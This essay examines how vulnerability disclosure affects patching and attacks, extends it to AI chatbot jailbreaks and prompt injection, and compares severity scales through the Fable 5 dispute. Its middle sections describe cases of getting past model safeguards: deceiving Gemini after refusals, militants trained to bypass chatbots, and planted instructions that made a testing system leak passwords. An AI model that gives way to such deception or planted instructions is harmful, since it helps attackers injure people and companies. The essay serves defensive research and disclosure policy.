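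Researchers have studied the effect of publicity on software repairs more carefully. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published software flaws, to compare how quickly vendors released patches with and without public disclosure. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

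The study also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, and that open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Vendors responded more slowly when CERT/CC wasn't involved. Arora and colleagues suggested that CERT/CC's contacts and its analysis of flaws might explain this. The study is therefore evidence for involving a coordinator, as well as for publication. A later version appeared in a journal as *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010).

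Repairing a flaw 29 days sooner doesn't necessarily make the public safer, because publication can also raise the daily danger until the repair arrives. Suppose a vendor would have taken 90 days to repair a flaw privately but takes 61 after immediate publication. On Schneier's idea of a window of exposure, publication reduces the total danger only if it raises the average daily danger by less than about half. If the private repair would have taken 45 days, publication cuts the time to 16, and the daily danger could rise to about 2.8 times its earlier level before the public was worse off. These sums assume that publication saves 29 days on every flaw, which it surely doesn't.

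An informal reanalysis, Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), used data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had made available. In the raw numbers, which can mislead, vendors took longer to patch flaws that were public. The blogger's explanation is that people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors dealt with those first.

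After adjusting for severity and other differences, the blogger concluded that private reporting made patches take 35% longer on average. In a revised version, the figure was 63%.

Neither figure is reliable, because the statistical model explained little of the variation in patching times. The direction of the effect is also in doubt. A positive coefficient in this type of model normally means that the patch came sooner, so the blogger's own labels would imply that private reporting was faster. The reanalysis therefore neither confirms nor refutes the original study.

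A study by the security company Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, which examined 473 publicly exploited flaws, suggests the opposite. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, the study found that publishing an exploit before a patch existed did not create a sense of urgency among companies to fix the problem.

The two results may be compatible. Arora and colleagues studied vendors that write patches, whereas Kenna and Cyentia studied the security of corporate networks, where much of the work is installing patches. Kenna and Cyentia also looked at the release of exploit code, which goes further than announcing a flaw. An announcement may put enough pressure on a vendor that working code adds little, as supporters of coordinated disclosure would hope, but neither study tested this directly.

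### Why chatbots may respond differently

A software patch has a release date, so researchers can count the days until it appears. A jailbreak may start to work less often without failing every time, and a later update may bring it back. To repeat the study by Arora and colleagues for chatbots, researchers would first have to decide how rarely a bypass must work before it counts as repaired.

Publicity may also encourage the wrong repair. When a story about a chatbot spreads, the quickest way to end the embarrassment is to block the example in the story. Readers who try it will see a refusal and may conclude that the company has solved the problem. Limiting the assistant's access to customer data would protect people better but would be much less visible.

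Publicity can also put pressure on the wrong company. A headline about Rufus embarrasses Amazon, even if the weakness lies in a model that Amazon bought from another company. Amazon is large enough to press its supplier for a repair, but a small shop probably isn't and may never learn which model its chatbot uses.

Publicity could in some ways work faster on chatbots than it did on software in 2001. An operator can change its assistant for everyone at once, or switch it off, as the Chevrolet dealership did. Blocking an assistant's access to order records may also be simpler than rewriting a complicated program. The results for software are most likely to apply to leaks of order records, which resemble ordinary software flaws, and least likely to apply to jailbreaks.

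### Repair times for AI flaws in 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have published a systematic study of how long AI companies take to repair reported flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that policymakers and the public still can't see how quickly vendors respond. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 AI incidents and 260 academic articles, and suggest that vendors may address AI flaws after researchers have written about them and incidents have occurred. But they measured when companies wrote rules, which doesn't show how long repairs took.

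The individual cases give only a rough idea.

| Finding | Time after the report |
|---|---|
| Stolen staff logins through Lenovo's Lena | Repaired in under six weeks |
| Theft of Gmail data through ChatGPT, reported by Radware in June 2025 | Repaired in roughly one to two months |
| Radware's way around that repair | Repaired in roughly three months |
| Chain of flaws in the unnamed retailer's assistant | Not repaired after 125 days, according to Rein |
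| BioShocking, in six assistants that use the web | Five not repaired after five to eight months, according to LayerX |

The contrast between Lenovo and BioShocking fits the expectation that ordinary software bugs are easier to repair than a model's tendency to follow planted text. But three of the companies LayerX contacted never answered, so the delay may be due to neglect as much as technical difficulty.

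These cases can't show whether publicity speeds repair. Cybernews waited for Lenovo's repair before publishing, whereas Rein and LayerX published while flaws were still open. Comparing the two groups would show longer repair times for the flaws published while open, but only because the finders had lost patience with slow vendors. To learn whether publication made a difference, someone would have to retest the unrepaired assistants afterwards. No such test has turned up for Rein's retailer or for the five assistants that LayerX listed as unrepaired.

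## Do attackers use what researchers publish?

Publishing a bypass may get it fixed sooner, but it may also help attackers in the meantime. It makes people less safe only if attackers read what researchers publish, couldn't easily have found something as good themselves, and can use the bypass before the vendor blocks it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask similar questions in their framework, and there is now some evidence on each.

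### What followed the posts about Rufus

Some people used bypasses of Rufus to get free access to the model underneath. Fast Company reports that Reddit users worked out in late 2025 that Rufus ran on Claude, then claimed to have got past Amazon's restrictions and used Claude without paying. The X post of March 2026 passed on a similar tip, which Tom's Hardware journalists then tried.

The evidence that attackers use published bypasses is weak. The Reddit users were describing their own successes, and Amazon hasn't said how many people tried, how many succeeded or what it cost. Fast Company supports its claim of heavy computing costs with a quotation from Lasso's 2024 post, which is older than the Reddit discussions. If the claims are true, the users mostly cost Amazon money. No known report describes a customer losing data or money because someone copied a published bypass of Rufus.

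It is also unclear whether the Reddit users learned anything from security researchers. Lasso, Tenable and 0Din had all published their work by February 2025, but Fast Company doesn't connect it to the Reddit discussions. The users seem to have learned from one another, so a rule against researchers publishing might not have stopped them.

Copying is clearer in the case of the Chevrolet dealership's chatbot, where other visitors repeated the one-dollar trick after the story spread. But the attention a bypass gets is a poor guide to how many people use it. The posts about McDonald's spread widely, although the bypass they described was probably fake.

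### Copied jailbreaks in Google's logs

Google can see what people type into its chatbot, Gemini, so it has better evidence than outsiders of how attackers use it. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) described attackers' jailbreak attempts as basic and reliant on publicly available prompts. According to Bitdefender's *Google Spotted Foreign Government Agents Using Gemini for Malicious Purposes*, attackers pasted in public jailbreaks with small changes to the final request, and Gemini refused. Fortune (2025) reports that attackers tried jailbreaks less often than they used Gemini for ordinary research, such as looking up possible targets.

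This is the most direct evidence that attackers read published jailbreaks. It also suggests that copying them often fails, perhaps because Google can read the same posts and prepare. But Google could count only the attempts it noticed, and a jailbreak that works may be harder to notice than one Gemini refuses.

A more skilled attacker could also do more with public material than paste it in. FAR.AI broke Gemini 3.1 Pro by combining techniques that Barton-Cooper and Gleave call simple and publicly available. The failures of early 2025 therefore don't show that published techniques are harmless.

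The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, described attackers who got past Gemini's refusals with simple deception. One attacker, linked to China, asked for help with a system it had already broken into. Gemini refused, but gave useful information after the attacker changed its approach. The attacker then used the new approach for other tasks, and Google thought the attacker had learned from the first exchange.

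If Google is right, this attacker found its bypass by trial and error and didn't need a researcher to publish one. But Google doesn't say where the idea came from, so the attacker may have read about it beforehand. Google also points out that the same questions would have been harmless from an honest user, which makes this kind of bypass hard to block completely.

By February 2026, criminals could buy access to a jailbroken model. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes Xanthorox, a service advertised as a custom, privately hosted AI for hacking. Google found that it ran on commercial models, including Gemini, and closed the accounts involved. Customers of such a service don't need to know how to jailbreak a model, so one capable reader of a published jailbreak could supply many people who would never have seen it. Google doesn't say whether Xanthorox's makers copied their jailbreaks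 or devised them.

In the same period, criminals got several chatbots to produce false repair instructions and sent victims links to the conversations. People who followed the instructions installed software that steals data. Google said the underlying fraud was well established, but that it had not seen criminals use AI companies' sharing features for it before. Criminals evidently adapt old methods to new products without waiting for researchers.

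The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) contains stronger evidence that attackers study old reports of software flaws. Some attackers were experimenting with a public collection of more than 85,000 cases that WooYun, a Chinese bug bounty platform, had gathered between 2010 and 2016. Someone had packaged the collection so that an AI model could use it to look for similar flaws in other software. The reports could still be useful for this even if companies have repaired most of the original flaws. Defenders can use the collection in the same way. Google doesn't link it to a successful attack.

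### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described operations the company had disrupted since December 2025. One attacker, probably connected to the criminal group ShinyHunters, appeared to collect bug bounty submissions while preparing attacks on particular companies. The attacker also claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies it had broken into and extorted.

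At least one criminal apparently both read researchers' reports and submitted some. This is a reason for caution when a finder offers to share a working attack privately with "other researchers", some of whom may be criminals.

Several of the attackers Anthropic describes also used free, published software that directs AI agents through the stages of a hack. This fits Schneier's worry about finished tools. But the software automates hacking in general, so we can infer little from its popularity about whether the same people would use a published jailbreak of a shopping assistant.

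Another case shows how quickly an attacker can reuse a working method. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions that made an AI company's testing system reveal its passwords for other AI services. The attacker then targeted about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, repeating one successful method with small changes. Anthropic doesn't suggest that the method came from a researcher. But if someone published an injection that worked on every shop using the same supplier's chatbot, a similar attacker could try it on all of them within a week.

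Some people don't need a bypass, because they can switch to a model that refuses less. Anthropic found a platform for biology researchers in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic doesn't claim that these researchers meant any harm, but an attacker could do the same. A published jailbreak helps an attacker little if another model will give an equally good answer, but it helps more if the jailbroken model is much more capable than the alternatives.

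### Who taught Boko Haram

The reports that Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak chatbots come from a study by Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University. She interviewed 27 former members in north-east Nigeria, in 57 interviews overall, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They said foreign jihadists had come to their camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. About 30 to 50 people attended one session, and the trainers supplied laptops and explained how to get past refusals.

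eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that one former member told Juelich the trainers had used a projector to show how chatbots worked. Both main factions later set up AI teams, which had five to 20 members according to ASIS International. When a chatbot refused a request, team members could ask the trainers for help or switch accounts. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*, citing The New York Times, reports that they relied on deception, much like the attackers Google had described.

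HSToday's summary doesn't say where the trainers learned their techniques. They may have read researchers' posts, copied ordinary users or experimented. Juelich thinks that knowledge of AI spreads between jihadist groups the same way as knowledge of weapons and drones, which suggests that most members depend on personal contacts rather than on anything they read. But one trainer who reads published jailbreaks can pass them on to many fighters.

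Juelich's interviews are good evidence that the training happened, since former members of rival factions gave similar accounts, but weaker evidence of how much it helped. Former members said AI had led to more powerful explosives and better planned attacks. Juelich doesn't measure the improvement, claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI, or test whether the techniques would work on current models.

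### Attacks on software before and after disclosure

For ordinary software, researchers have counted attacks directly. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used data from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. Attacks on a honeypot are easy to recognize because anyone who contacts one probably has malicious intent. The honeypots recorded traffic in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003.

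The researchers chose 328 software flaws at random from a public database and searched the traffic for attempts to exploit them. At the start, 210 of the flaws were public and had a patch, 80 were public without a patch, and 38 were still secret. The researchers could recognize attacks on the secret flaws because they did the analysis after those flaws had become public.

They began with a simple model of when an attack is worthwhile. Suppose an attacker can make κ attempts, each costing c, and gains ρ from each success. A fraction n of computers has the flaw, and a fraction θ of their owners has repaired it, so each attempt succeeds with probability n(1 − θ). If a working exploit costs C₀ to develop or obtain, the attack pays when

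C₀ < κ[ρn(1 − θ) − c].

For example, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at 10 cents each, with a 5% chance of gaining $10 each time, can expect to make $400 before paying for the exploit. That wouldn't cover an exploit that costs $1,000 to develop, but the attack is profitable if someone has posted one for free. Publication can therefore encourage attacks by lowering the exploit's cost (C₀), and discourage them by leading more people to protect themselves. The model doesn't show which effect is larger, so the researchers examined data.

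On average, public flaws with a patch attracted more attacks than either secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication, then fell rapidly. When a vendor patched a flaw that had been secret, attacks jumped and then declined. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, but they gradually increased again.

These results count against the idea that announcing a flaw always starts a wave of attacks. But people may announce a flaw because they have noticed attacks on it, in which case the attacks might have peaked anyway. The honeypots also couldn't detect attacks aimed at a particular organization, and they recorded attempted attacks rather than harm to real users. By the last period only five flaws were still secret, so the findings about secret flaws depend mostly on the earlier months.

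The jump in attacks after a patch probably has no close equivalent for shopping assistants. Attackers can find a flaw in desktop software by comparing the versions before and after a patch, but an operator repairs a chatbot on its own servers, where attackers never see the change. A detailed blog post published after the repair could still have a similar effect if other shops have the same weakness.

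*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a later journal article, compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks on more targets, but didn't change the total number of attacks. The effect was stronger when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy defenders.

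The two studies are compatible because the 2006 study covers whether and when a flaw became public, while the later article covers how people disclosed it. The later article matters more for the dispute over working attacks. The same number of attacks does more damage if they come earlier, when fewer people have protected themselves. This supports withholding the details until the flaw is fixed, as coordinated disclosure does.

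### How AI changes the delay

Threat reports give some support to Kevin Curran's claim that AI shortens the time between disclosure and attack. In its May 2026 report, Google describes a group called APT45 that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test published exploits. Google thought building such a large stock of exploits would have been impractical without AI. Anthropic describes criminals racing to exploit newly patched flaws on a large scale. These accounts show that attackers use AI for this work, but not how many days it saves between publication and the first attack. Measuring that would require the dates of both events for many flaws.

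AI also makes it easier for attackers to find flaws themselves, so they gain less from publication. Google identified a criminal group with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and had high confidence that the group had used AI to find the flaw and write the exploit. Google reported the flaw to the vendor, possibly before anyone could exploit it. If criminals increasingly find flaws without published research, an embargo protects customers for less time and vendors have more reason to fix flaws quickly.

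If a published chatbot bypass works when pasted in, attackers may be able to use it almost immediately. The danger then depends mainly on how soon the operator blocks it and whether small changes to the bypass defeat the block.

### Why the public record is incomplete

People have no reason to report that a copied jailbreak failed, and criminals have good reason to hide one that worked. Vendors have logs that would show both outcomes, but they publish only selected cases. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found, not typical misuse, so copying old jailbreaks could be common and still be missing from its examples.

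The logs have gaps too. Vendors recognize well-known jailbreaks more easily than new ones, so the attacks they detect could make copying look more common than it is. Criminals who use stolen accounts are also harder to identify, and a vendor can't see what someone does after giving up and moving to another company's model.

### A study that vendors could run

Vendors could learn much more by counting attempts to use a bypass before and after a dated disclosure. CERT/CC's 2025 note on two jailbreaks would be a good first case, because most of the companies heard about them 50 days before the public did. Attempts before the companies heard would show how many people already knew the methods. Attempts during the 50 days would show whether any private repairs worked, and later attempts would show how much publication added to the total.

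Because the note contained no prompts, this would test the effect of publishing a general description. Amazon could test the effect of publishing full steps by searching its logs from before and after 0Din's blog post. Lasso's post about Rufus would be less useful, because Rufus reached all US customers the next day and the number of attempts would probably have risen anyway.

Jailbreaking may also become more popular for reasons unrelated to any one disclosure, so the vendor would need a comparison group of similar bypasses that it knows about but nobody has published. Suppose attempts to use a published bypass rise from 20 to 200 per million conversations, while attempts to use comparable unpublished ones rise from 20 to 40. The estimated effect of publication is (200 − 20) − (40 − 20), or 160 extra attempts per million. Those attempts would produce 80 extra successes if the bypass works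 half the time, or about three if a repair has reduced its success rate to one in 50.

| What the vendor counts | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Matching attempts before disclosure | Whether people had already found the bypass |
| Days until the first rise in attempts | How much time a vendor has to respond |
| The share of attempts that succeed | Whether the repair holds when people vary the wording |
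| What people ask for once they succeed | Whether they want free essays or help with a crime |
| The number of separate accounts | Whether many people are copying or a few are persisting |

The vendor would have to recognize reworded copies of published bypasses without counting innocent conversations, so an outside researcher should check a sample of the matches. The vendor could publish totals without revealing customers' messages.

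In a stronger study, a coordinator such as CERT/CC could randomly choose which harmless off-task bypasses to describe in general terms and which to publish in full, and vendors could then compare attempts to use each group. Nobody could ethically do this with a jailbreak that helps people make weapons.

Even a good study could easily miss rare but terrible uses. If a vendor examined 3,000 copied attempts and found no serious criminals, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. That result would be reassuring if the bypass only got people free essays from a shopping assistant, but not if it got them instructions that could kill many people.

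## How serious is a bypass of a shopping assistant?

How much a finder should publish about a bypass depends on how serious it is. A bypass that gets free essays from a shop's chatbot would do little harm even if thousands of people copied it, but one that gives a customer's address to a single stranger could do a great deal. The AI industry has no agreed way to measure seriousness. In 2026 Anthropic drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. 0Din, the programme that reported one of the Rufus flaws, grades a wider range of findings by what it pays for them. The two systems can rate the same bypass of a shopping assistant very differently.

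### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

| Axis | What the grader asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
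| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single software flaw | Many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into a real attack? | Skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
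| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | It is already public |

A finding that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever it would have scored on the other axes. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then, when supposedly no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

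The total sets the minimum severity level. A grader may raise the level but not lower it, for instance if nobody can fix the weakness soon or if one of the model's answers is dangerous enough by itself. This makes it harder for a vendor to argue for a lower level after a bad result, but it doesn't help if the vendor scored capability gain too low.

Grading a jailbreak before publication can make publishing it look safer than it is. The jailbreak can score zero on the discoverability axis while a trusted finder keeps it secret, then get the full score on the day she posts it. She would do better to grade it twice, once as a secret and once as a public post, and compare the results. If the capability gain is zero, the two grades are the same, which supports publishing harmless bypasses freely.

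Measuring capability gain against other available tools makes sense because it shows what one more bypass would add. But a jailbreak then counts as less severe whenever another company releases a model with weak guardrails, so every developer could excuse its own failures by pointing to another's.

### What 0Din pays for

0Din's *AI Bug Bounty* pays $500 for a low-severity finding, such as unsafe output in reply to a single message. It pays $2,500 for a medium-severity finding, a tier that includes attacks that take several messages, bypasses that work on models from different providers, and extraction of a system prompt. It pays $5,000 for a high-severity finding, which might expose sensitive information or misuse the tools a model can operate. The "severe" tier pays $15,000 and includes running code remotely and stealing data from another customer of the same service. 0Din has elsewhere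 offered $500 to $1,000 for a typical jailbreak, so it may have changed its rates.

These tiers depend partly on harm and partly on how a bypass works and how many products it affects. 0Din's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a separate scoring system, in which a method that breaks ten models is more serious than one that breaks a single model. Anthropic's four axes don't include the number of affected models. The capability gain on Anthropic's scale may even fall if weaker models already give the same answers.

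Both approaches are reasonable, but capability gain is more useful for deciding what to publish because it indicates how much an attacker would benefit from reading about the bypass. The number of affected models indicates how many companies need a warning, which matters to a small shop with an off-the-shelf chatbot.

### Three cases

The grades below are the author's own, not Anthropic's or 0Din's. Anthropic's scale covers only misuse for hacking, so none of these cases strictly belongs on it, and the grades in that column apply its reasoning by analogy. The last column uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for ordinary software flaws. CVSS scores a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easy it is to exploit and how much it damages a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

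| Case | Anthropic's scale, by analogy | 0Din's tiers | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retail chatbot writes a customer's essay | CJS-0 | Low at most | Close to zero |
| It gives unsafe advice that is easy to find elsewhere | CJS-0 | Low, or medium if the bypass works across providers | A poor fit |
| It shows customers' orders to strangers | A poor fit | High, perhaps severe | 7.5, or high |

The essay is the easiest to grade. Other chatbots will write one for free, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops there, even if the bypass is public and works on the first try. 0Din might pay $500 for it as a minor policy violation, or nothing. The retailer still pays for the computing, but it can calculate that cost from its accounts without a severity scale. The grade would change if a shop's assistant gave customers access to a model with dangerous skills that its developer otherwise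 restricted to approved users.

As an example of unsafe advice, Tenable got information about growing cannabis from Rufus. That information would also rate CJS-0 by analogy, provided that somebody has checked that equally clear and accurate advice is available elsewhere. 0Din might pay $500 for it if the attack needed only one message, or $2,500 if it needed several. The larger reward may be fair for a more interesting technique, but the advice is no more harmful.

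Anthropic's scale could also understate the danger of more harmful advice, such as instructions for making poisons or explosives. On the capability axis, the grader asks whether the output helps experts as well as novices, which is a sensible way to identify the most dangerous hacking tools. But much of the danger from poisons or explosives may come from novices who couldn't make them without clear instructions. A grader who gave those instructions a low score because a chemist wouldn't need them would underestimate that danger.

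The leaked orders show why Anthropic's scale shouldn't be used for everything. A stranger who looks up someone's address gains information but no new hacking skill, so a literal grader could score the capability gain as zero and rate the leak the same as the essay. 0Din's tiers work better because they cover theft of sensitive information, though it's unclear whether a leak within one shop would qualify for the $15,000 tier.

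CVSS is the best fit when an assistant exposes customers' orders, because this is essentially an ordinary software flaw. Suppose anyone on the internet can look up orders without logging in, with no special conditions and no action by the victim. Under CVSS version 3.1, this ease of attack adds about 3.9 points, and a serious loss of confidentiality, with no power to change or delete anything, adds about 3.6. The total is 7.5, which counts as high, the same rating Tenable gave the flaw in Yuma's chatbot. If the assistant revealed only limited information, the confidentiality score would fall to about 1.4 and the total to 5.3, which is medium.

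A CVSS score still leaves out things such as how many customers the shop has and how much a leak could harm a particular person. A leaked address is far more dangerous to someone hiding from a violent former partner than to most people. A finder who publishes a notice should therefore describe the exposed data as well as give the score.

CVSS is much less useful for rating a jailbreak that produces unsafe advice, because the person harmed may never have used the chatbot and the retailer's computers aren't damaged. Capability gain is the better starting point for that kind of jailbreak.

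### Whether an exposed system prompt matters

0Din pays five times as much for extracting a system prompt as for unsafe output in reply to a single message. Anthropic leaves exposure of a system prompt off its scale. It publishes its models' system prompts and doesn't try to prevent the models from revealing them.

This is partly because Anthropic and a retailer have different things to lose. Anthropic already lets the public read its instructions to Claude. A retailer's prompt might contain internal business policies or help an attacker get past other guardrails, as the Rufus findings suggested.

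The damage depends on what the prompt contains, so it would be more accurate to grade the contents. A password, for example, should get the same grade as the system it unlocks, which can be calculated with CVSS.

### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement about how serious one jailbreak was led to the worldwide withdrawal of two Anthropic models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had released both on 9 June as versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 had much stronger guardrails and was open to the public.

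Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did that day.

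On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

The government argued that Anthropic had refused a chance to act. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote on X that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his argument that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. Sacks also pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

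In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. At least five other companies had also called senior officials, so the government wasn't reacting to Amazon alone. The government reportedly suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak too, but Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the evidence for this was unclear. Anthropic said officials never raised the subject during the discussions.

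Anthropic and the administration give very different accounts of the last few hours. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and provided no details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. No public record of the calls has turned up to show which account is right.

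Anthropic also disputed the severity of the bypass. It later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. In Anthropic's view, the bypass unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's filters had been blocking as a precaution. Anthropic warned that if governments recalled models over jailbreaks this narrow, developers could hardly release new ones.

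An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. It is unclear whether he expected the government to restrict Fable 5. Nolan reports that it is also unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative, since an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion of the model.

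When Fable 5 returned, Amy Herzog, head of security at Amazon's cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the guardrails' most important job is to keep adversaries from using the models for deep research into software flaws. That may explain why Amazon took the bypass seriously even though Anthropic considered the results routine. Herzog added that an Amazon team had helped Anthropic improve the protections, and she welcomed its work on grading jailbreaks.

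Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, largely agreed with Anthropic. In *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used only known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, and had not found new ones in real software. In a post for Luta Security, she wrote that this was ordinary defensive work, not a guardrail bypass.

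Kahn (2026), writing for Fortune, adds that the same output could help an attacker find flaws. He also reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order. The letter is good evidence of what experts thought about restricting such models, but weaker evidence about this jailbreak. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report.

### How access returned

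Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. Meanwhile, lawyers were questioning the order itself. An essay for the Harvard Law Review discussed whether a company exports anything when its model answers a person abroad.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer guardrails. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department kept the restrictions on Fable 5, probably because that model was meant for the general public. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

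By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. It opened the reporting channel for Fable 5 jailbreaks around the same time.

According to Tom's Hardware, Fable 5 could still identify the flaws in Amazon's report, but the filter now catches the request and sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic showed that it could block one technique, but it admits that the filter also catches a larger number of harmless programming requests. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that this was the damage to defensive work she had predicted.

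An agreed scale would have narrowed the argument considerably. If weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, the jailbreak added little or no capability and belonged at or near the bottom of Anthropic's scale. If it gave access to skills that only Mythos had, it could have rated much higher. Someone with the report could have tested this by giving the same tasks to other models, and officials could have seen the results before deciding whether to restrict Fable 5.

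Anthropic drafted its scale after the dispute, and its own evidence was strongest on the first axis, which is a good reason for someone else to do the scoring. The axis may still be a sound one. Shevlane and Dafoe begin with much the same question about what attackers could do anyway, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the scale.

### Who should grade

A vendor that grades a jailbreak of its own product has reasons to score it low. A high grade may require it to pay more, fix the flaw sooner and admit a failure to customers. Since June 2026, a developer may also fear that the government will restrict its model.

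Finders have the opposite incentive. 0Din's highest tier pays 30 times as much as its lowest, and a security company can use a frightening grade to attract customers. 0Din's incentives are mixed. It sells test software, threat intelligence and detection tools based on the findings it accepts, so severe findings are good advertising, but it has to pay larger rewards for them.

Amazon's position was even more complicated. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan, and sold access to Claude through its cloud business, so it stood to lose from the withdrawal of Fable 5. It also develops Nova, a rival family of models. An outside grader would have had neither interest, though the published accounts don't show that either one affected Amazon's report.

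A government can have interests too. Anthropic and the Trump administration had already fallen out over military use of Anthropic's models, and Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility raised doubts about its motives. Sacks denied any connection. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, has the technical skills to grade jailbreaks, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

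Expertise alone may not make a reviewer acceptable. Moussouris serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Kahn reports an unnamed source's claim that choosing her may have made the dispute worse because officials saw her as a political opponent.

One way to reduce these conflicts is to separate the tests from the final grade. The finder and the vendor could each score every axis and give their reasons. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could then repeat the tests they disagreed on and publish both sets of scores, but not the attack. The coordinator's fee should be the same whatever the result.

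Independent testing would be too expensive for every bypass. A retailer and a customer can settle the severity of a free essay between themselves, because the rating matters little. For leaked orders, outsiders can already use CVSS's standard questions to check a vendor's score. Independent testing is most worth the money when the two sides' severity ratings are several levels apart, or when a rating that is too low could lead to deaths.
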